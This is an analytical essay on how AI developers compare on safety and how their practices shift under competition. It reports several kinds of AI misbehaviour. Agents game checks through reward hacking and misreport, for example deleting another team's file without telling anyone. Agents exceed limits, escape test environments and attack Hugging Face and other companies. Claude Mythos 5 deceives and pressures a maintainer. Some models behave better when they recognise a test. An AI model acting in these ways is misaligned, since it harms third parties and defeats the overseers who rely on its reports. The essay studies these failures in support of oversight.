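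The reviewers relied partly on news reports and lawsuits to assess harms that have already happened. They gave xAI a failing grade after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors. They also considered lawsuits that blame products linked to OpenAI and Google for users' suicides, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety.

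The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, so its silence may explain some of the fall. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a call, which the institute organised in 2025, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. But secrecy doesn't obviously explain the gap among the top companies. Going by the letter grades, Anthropic's advantage over Google would be about the same without the information-sharing domain.

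The institute also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the usual difference between two experts. (The index gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.) Another non-profit, SaferAI, updated its own ratings of companies' published safety frameworks in July. But it supplied the institute with indicators and evidence for that domain of the index, so agreement between the two ratings would only weakly confirm either.

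eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use. That requires testing the models themselves.

### How often models cheat

The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its AI model tests, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own) exploits a flaw in how its work is checked, or breaks a rule, instead of doing the job properly. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeated each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

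| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The small gaps between models are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The gap between Grok 4.7 and the other companies' newest models is much too large to be due to chance.

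Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the board's safety committee. His role there is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first in Gray Swan's tests.

Google does much better on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which measures how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that two Gemini 4 models did best, with a chance of about 2.5% or less of giving way at least once in 15 different attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. The chance was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

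Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reversing the companies' order on Gray Swan's list. In July, AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they went beyond the task's scope or broke its rules, for example by looking up a published answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. These models were older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, so the reversal could mean that OpenAI has improved faster, or that its models are more likely to cheat in this way.

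Instructions can affect how models behave more than differences between the leading companies do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but four models cheated more after a warning. Earlier audits found far less cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark.

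Some of that difference may come from how hard the auditors looked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect whether a model used one.

### Variation within a company

The cheating rates of Google's two most different models in the table are 54.8 points apart. That is more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7, and far more than the gap between the best models of any two of the three main contenders. Knowing that Google built a model is therefore little help in predicting how often it will cheat.

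Comparing the spread within companies with the spread between them shows how much the company's name predicts. If each developer had its own characteristic level of safety, its models would cluster together. Let x be a model's cheating rate, m the average of all the models, m_c the average for company c and n_c the number of models from that company. The share of the variation that goes with the company is then

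Σ n_c(m_c − m)² / Σ(x − m)²

The top line adds up how far the company averages are from the overall average, and the bottom line does the same for individual models. A share of 100% would mean all of a company's models cheat equally often. A share near zero would mean the companies have about the same average, and the variation is between models from the same company.

The company accounts for 41% of the variation among the eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the table, compared with an average of 29% if the company names were assigned at random. Without Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belong to earlier generations, it accounts for 75%, compared with 40% by chance. Neither result is statistically significant with so few models. The results are consistent with a real difference among the companies' newest models and a much weaker one when older versions are included.

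AISI's test has the same limitation. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model, but with only five models, a complete separation in one direction or the other would occur by chance one time in five even if the developer made no difference.

Models from the same company can also differ widely, which suggests that a model's conduct is not a fixed trait of its developer. Anthropic's rate fell by ten points between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, under the same owners and chief executive. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and that the researchers blame developers' training and alignment techniques. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating, and one that is behind can catch up within a release or two. Each company's most capable models are the ones to compare when assessing the danger of losing control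 of the most advanced AI. Cheaper models may matter more for everyday harm if more people use them.

### When agents attacked real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a cybersecurity benchmark in an environment meant to be closed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for the evaluator METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

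The attack was one of many incidents. *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

In a similar incident during an AISI test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. AISI said no harm resulted. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that AISI also saw unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents.

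AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Gemini also hacked three companies in the first known breakout by Google's AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026).

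### Is it one company's failure?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack should not be dismissed as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei thinks every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Models from all three main contenders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have attacked outside companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, and the report about Gemini describes an attack by Google's model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of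 test environments or faked results. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack doubt that better security alone would prevent more such attacks, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

But the record doesn't show that the companies are equally prone to such incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's agents break out once in every 100 million runs and another's break out five times as often. Over a billion runs each, the first company can expect ten breakouts and the second 50. Both will appear in the news, and both could say that this happens to everyone, despite the difference in their rates. Comparing real companies would require knowing how many agents each one ran, for how long and with what access, and developers rarely publish this information.

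Amodei also has a stake in the answer. Anthropic wants rules that bind the whole industry, and those are easier to justify if the whole industry has the problem. Describing Anthropic's own incidents as less severe also favours Anthropic. Still, Amodei admitted to incidents at Anthropic, and the AISI test and the report about Google don't depend on Amodei's account.

A problem shared by every developer could be a sign of structural determinism. All the leading companies train their models by rewarding success on tasks, and competition gives them a reason to deploy agents quickly. But three companies can make the same mistake without being forced to, and if cheating comes from training techniques, as AISI believes, a developer might be able to choose better ones.

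### Incidents that nobody reports

The number of incidents in a company's public record is the product of three quantities:

published incidents = actual incidents × share the company finds × share it publishes

In this invented example, company B has twice as many incidents as company A but looks far better in public.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Share the company finds | 80% | 25% |
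| Share of those it publishes | 100% | 20% |
| Published incidents | 16 | 2 |

OpenAI's 19 cases are hard to interpret for this reason. They show that its agents have misbehaved repeatedly, but not that its agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published two cases or none. xAI's agents cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, so having few published cases for xAI would be weak evidence that its agents behave well in use.

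Even a published incident can look quite different once outsiders investigate it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training, and it could redact their report. It also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reported that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything about the attack. (Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.)

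User reports avoid some of this dependence on companies. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people have described in public. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified, and a popular product will attract more of them than an unpopular one with the same faults, so they are more useful for learning what goes wrong than for ranking developers.

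### Models that recognise a test

Controlled tests avoid the problem of disclosure, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that two models each cheat in 10% of runs in ordinary use and never cheat when they recognise a test. If one recognises 80% of tests and the other 20%, their measured cheating rates will be 2% and 8%, even though they cheat equally often in ordinary use.

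Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or that its awareness might be harder to see. Forkast favours the second explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than its predecessor did at similar effort.

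GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the best result on Gray Swan's cheating test, also raises this worry. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than earlier models did. This doesn't prove that its cheating rate of 0.8% is misleading, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. Anthropic's newer models show a similar pattern. In AISI's replay, they attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may be a response to the test.

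Asking the model what it did isn't a reliable check either. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time.

### From small misconduct to rare disasters

There is some evidence that minor cheating leads to worse conduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause larger problems when more is. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. The Hugging Face attack also began as an attempt to fool an automatic scorer. A company whose models cheat half the time should probably worry people more than one whose models rarely do.

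The company whose models cheat least often may not have the lowest risk of catastrophe, because some models' cheats are more likely to do severe damage. Suppose that model A cheats in 1% of runs and one in every 1,000 of its cheats does severe damage, while model B cheats in 10% of runs but only one in every 100,000 of its cheats does. In a million runs, A would cause ten severe incidents and B would cause one, even though B cheats ten times as often.

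Tests of a practical size can't measure the severe cases directly. If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, 125 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 2.4%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and a company may run its agents far more often than that.

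Tests of single agents may also miss what happens in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs thousands of agents together could therefore have a serious incident even if its models score well when tested individually.

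A developer's precautions may be better evidence about rare disasters than the number of times its models have misbehaved, because a company can prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that these precautions differ between companies. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its safety framework and provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI lets its leadership override its internal safety advisers, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who besides the executives can stop a release. These arrangements would matter most when a company had a valuable model ready and a rival close behind.

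## What happens to a careful developer's practices under competition?

A developer that takes a costly precaution may keep it, drop it, or see its rivals copy it. Structural determinism predicts that competition will make the developer drop it, as in Polborn's model, where every firm lowers its precautions to the level of the most reckless one. People who believe in a race to the top expect rivals to copy it. In 2025 and 2026, the leading American companies dropped some precautions and copied others from their rivals. One company kept its limits in a dispute with a customer and lost that customer.

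### Promises that companies have loosened

OpenAI's safety policy, published after the board crisis of 2023, at first ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI replaced that limit in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the policy and said it would address the issue through its terms of service and by monitoring users.

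A new clause dealt with rivals. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability and without comparable protection. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
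- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release of an unprotected model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attackers. If 80 of those 90 can succeed with the rival's model instead, the safeguards prevent only ten attacks. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, since a second unsafe system would still be dangerous even if a rival had already released one.

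The third condition also limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both followed this clause, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. How far their standards could fall would then depend on companies that had made no such promise.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them. The framework was stricter in some ways, since OpenAI also committed to publishing reports on how well its safeguards work. But The Decoder pointed out that the revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

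Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3, from February 2026, made a much larger change by dropping the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had not acted and that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It promised regular risk reports instead, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry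 should do.

According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise applies only when Anthropic is ahead, so its conduct as a follower could understate how careful it would be in the lead. However, its own executives judge whether both conditions hold.

Google changed its rules on how customers use AI. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

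All three companies cited competition from other developers or countries as a reason, as structural determinism predicts. But that may not have been their real reason, since competition is a more respectable reason to give than revenue. A new American government that was more supportive of fast development and military AI had also taken office in January 2025.

Laws now make it harder to loosen a policy quietly. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, largely to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The California law requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but it does not prohibit the changes.

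### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its suppliers allow every lawful use, on the grounds that the law and military commanders, not the company selling a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

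On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Defense Department contracts that spring.

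The refusal came two days after version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In one week, Anthropic gave up one promise because of its rivals and kept another even though it lost a powerful customer. Its leaders may have cared more about the second promise, or keeping it may have risked less. The contract was worth at most $200 million, against annualised revenue of about $14 billion at the time, while a pause in training could have dropped Anthropic from the leading developers. But the supply-chain designation threatened much more than the contract, and Anthropic still didn't give way.

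Other suppliers quickly took its place. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the agreement included the same two limits, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. A few days later, after criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Google reached an agreement in April, reportedly for any lawful government purpose.

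The department still got advanced AI after the refusal, so the refusal could only have changed the terms or the quality of what it got. It probably did change the terms, because without a public quarrel over surveillance, few people would have read OpenAI's contract closely enough to make the company add the wording. Nobody outside the government can tell whether that wording has prevented any surveillance. Quality may have mattered too. Axios reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the ban. If the report is right, a company with a clearly better model can refuse some uses and still be hard to replace, an advantage that a trailing company lacks.

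By June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was calling for rules to make autonomous weapons accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders. Such rules would bind the department whichever company supplied it, whereas a single supplier's terms cover only the use of its own products.

### How good practices might spread

Amodei describes a race to the top in which rivals feel pressure from recruits who tell them why they chose another company, and sometimes from customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that a company has published, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions that people tend to overlook. The Pentagon dispute offers some support for the claim that customers exert pressure, since Anthropic's app became the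 most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. But the downloads followed a burst of publicity, and they don't show that customers will pay for less visible precautions such as better security.

Amodei adds that a race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that leading involves a tradeoff, because it gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

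The assumption in Gan's model that a year of safety research cuts the danger by about 64% can be used to illustrate how much harm a careful leader could do by speeding up AI development. On that assumption, 36% of the danger remains after a year of research, and √0.36 = 60% remains after six months. If a careful leader brought dangerous AI forward by six months, an invented figure, the world would lose six months of safety research, and the leader's example would have to reduce the danger by 40% in some other way to break even. If the leader brought it forward by only one month, a reduction of about 8% would be enough. Nobody has measured how much a careful leader speeds up dangerous AI or how much its example reduces the danger.

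Written safety policies are the best-known practice to have spread. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023, the same month that METR, then called ARC Evals, published a description of the idea. By February 2025, METR could list policies from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so did METR's proposal. Governments also obtained promises from 16 companies to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies can also follow each other in loosening their policies, and by February 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had made some of their restraint depend on what rivals did.

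In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers adopt positions it had held for years. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic influenced them, because the risks became more obvious over the same period and the companies may have changed their minds for that reason.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Independent testers had usually seen a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

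The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluations itself, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has several reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

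METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

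On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
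| Duration | Meant to be continuous | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and their records |
| What the company can keep out of print | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

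All three evaluators may tell the public when such restrictions affect their conclusions. Transluce may also report which access requests OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

METR has a much wider remit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Since the evaluator is the same, the difference must come from the companies or from what METR negotiated with each. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR first examines OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire has a different role at OpenAI, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks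 this looks a lot like contract work.

Some safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

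Anthropic's written terms are better, but they still leave the public dependent on trust. In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, since the evidence concerned how AI accelerates AI research, but it means that competition limits openness even at a company that wants to be open. METR could still disagree in public, which is a check on the company's judgment that earlier safety policies did not provide. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning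 threshold.

### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

The timing suggests that Amodei's commitment prompted Altman's. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, the weekend Amodei's essay appeared, and used much the same words. Mowshowitz treats the promise as a direct response to Anthropic's. If Amodei hadn't made his commitment, Altman might well have promised something, but probably not the same thing or on the same weekend.

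However, both companies faced the same events. The Hugging Face attack happened at OpenAI, which had let METR's investigators into its offices by August. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after the summer's incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In August, OpenAI had published a post about pacing its model development, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' web pages. So OpenAI didn't need Amodei's essay to start thinking about slowing down.

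Government pressure is another explanation. In September both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. The programme is much closer to the accord's looser wording than to "employee-like access".

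In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI's exercise came after Anthropic's, but METR brought the practice to OpenAI, and the Hugging Face attack had meanwhile given the company a pressing reason to accept.

Most plausibly, the incidents created the demand for outside scrutiny, the accord set a minimum that companies could meet, and Anthropic's example increased what OpenAI promised more than what it delivered. Promising access requires little of a company until someone asks for it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will test whether OpenAI delivers what it promised.

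### Agreeing to slow down

Embedded evaluators were the first step in Amodei's September plan for pacing. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. The evaluators come first because nobody could verify the later steps without them. Hidden progress creates the same problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

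Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems clearly enough to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. In November he outlined laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

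Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favourably to the September essay. So far, this agreement in principle hasn't changed release schedules much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models within nine days in November.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), that Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i in a text of N words,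 then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Companies could measure it cheaply on any text the model hasn't seen.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its agents became far more capable. Reinforcement learning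 may also be where models learn to cheat. Still, OpenAI released its perplexity figures first and Anthropic followed within weeks, so disclosure can evidently spread from OpenAI to Anthropic as well as the other way.

### Objections to leaving it to the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says but doubts that good intentions will survive. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He also thinks that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company would drop any part that got in its way.

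Karpf is especially critical of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. An evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

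Karpf is partly right, since a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and the February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy shows that Anthropic does withdraw promises. But Karpf is less fair in describing Amodei's position as trust in self-regulation. In June Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold and the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced in August are also some evidence against capture.

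Cotra raises a different problem that would remain even if the evaluators were perfectly independent. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control. An evaluator may therefore be able to confirm that a company followed its procedure without knowing whether the procedure works.

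Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To a customer, four rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly look much like a cartel. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

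Under competition law, the legal risk falls mainly on joint action. A company may slow down alone, publish its methods or invite evaluators in without its rivals' consent, and a law that set the pace for everyone would remove the need for a private agreement. Amodei and Hassabis have both said that acting together would let their companies slow down, but competition law makes that the hardest option.

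## Does it matter whether the United States or China leads?

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could carry on. Many Americans who would otherwise favour caution therefore want to move quickly, because they think a Chinese lead would be worse. Whether they are right may depend on the danger in question. Developers could lose control of their AI, criminals or terrorists could misuse it, or a government could use it to dominate other countries or its own people. A government that keeps a tight grip on its AI is less likely to lose control of it, but may be better able to oppress people with it.

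### How a country differs from a company

Safety practices can differ more between companies in the same country than between the averages for two countries. On the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored at least a full grade higher than any Chinese company, but xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese ones. The effect of an American lead on safety therefore depends on which American company is ahead.

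Companies in the leading country also still race each other. Chinese models are probably months behind American ones, so much of the pressure on American companies to hurry seems to come from other American companies.

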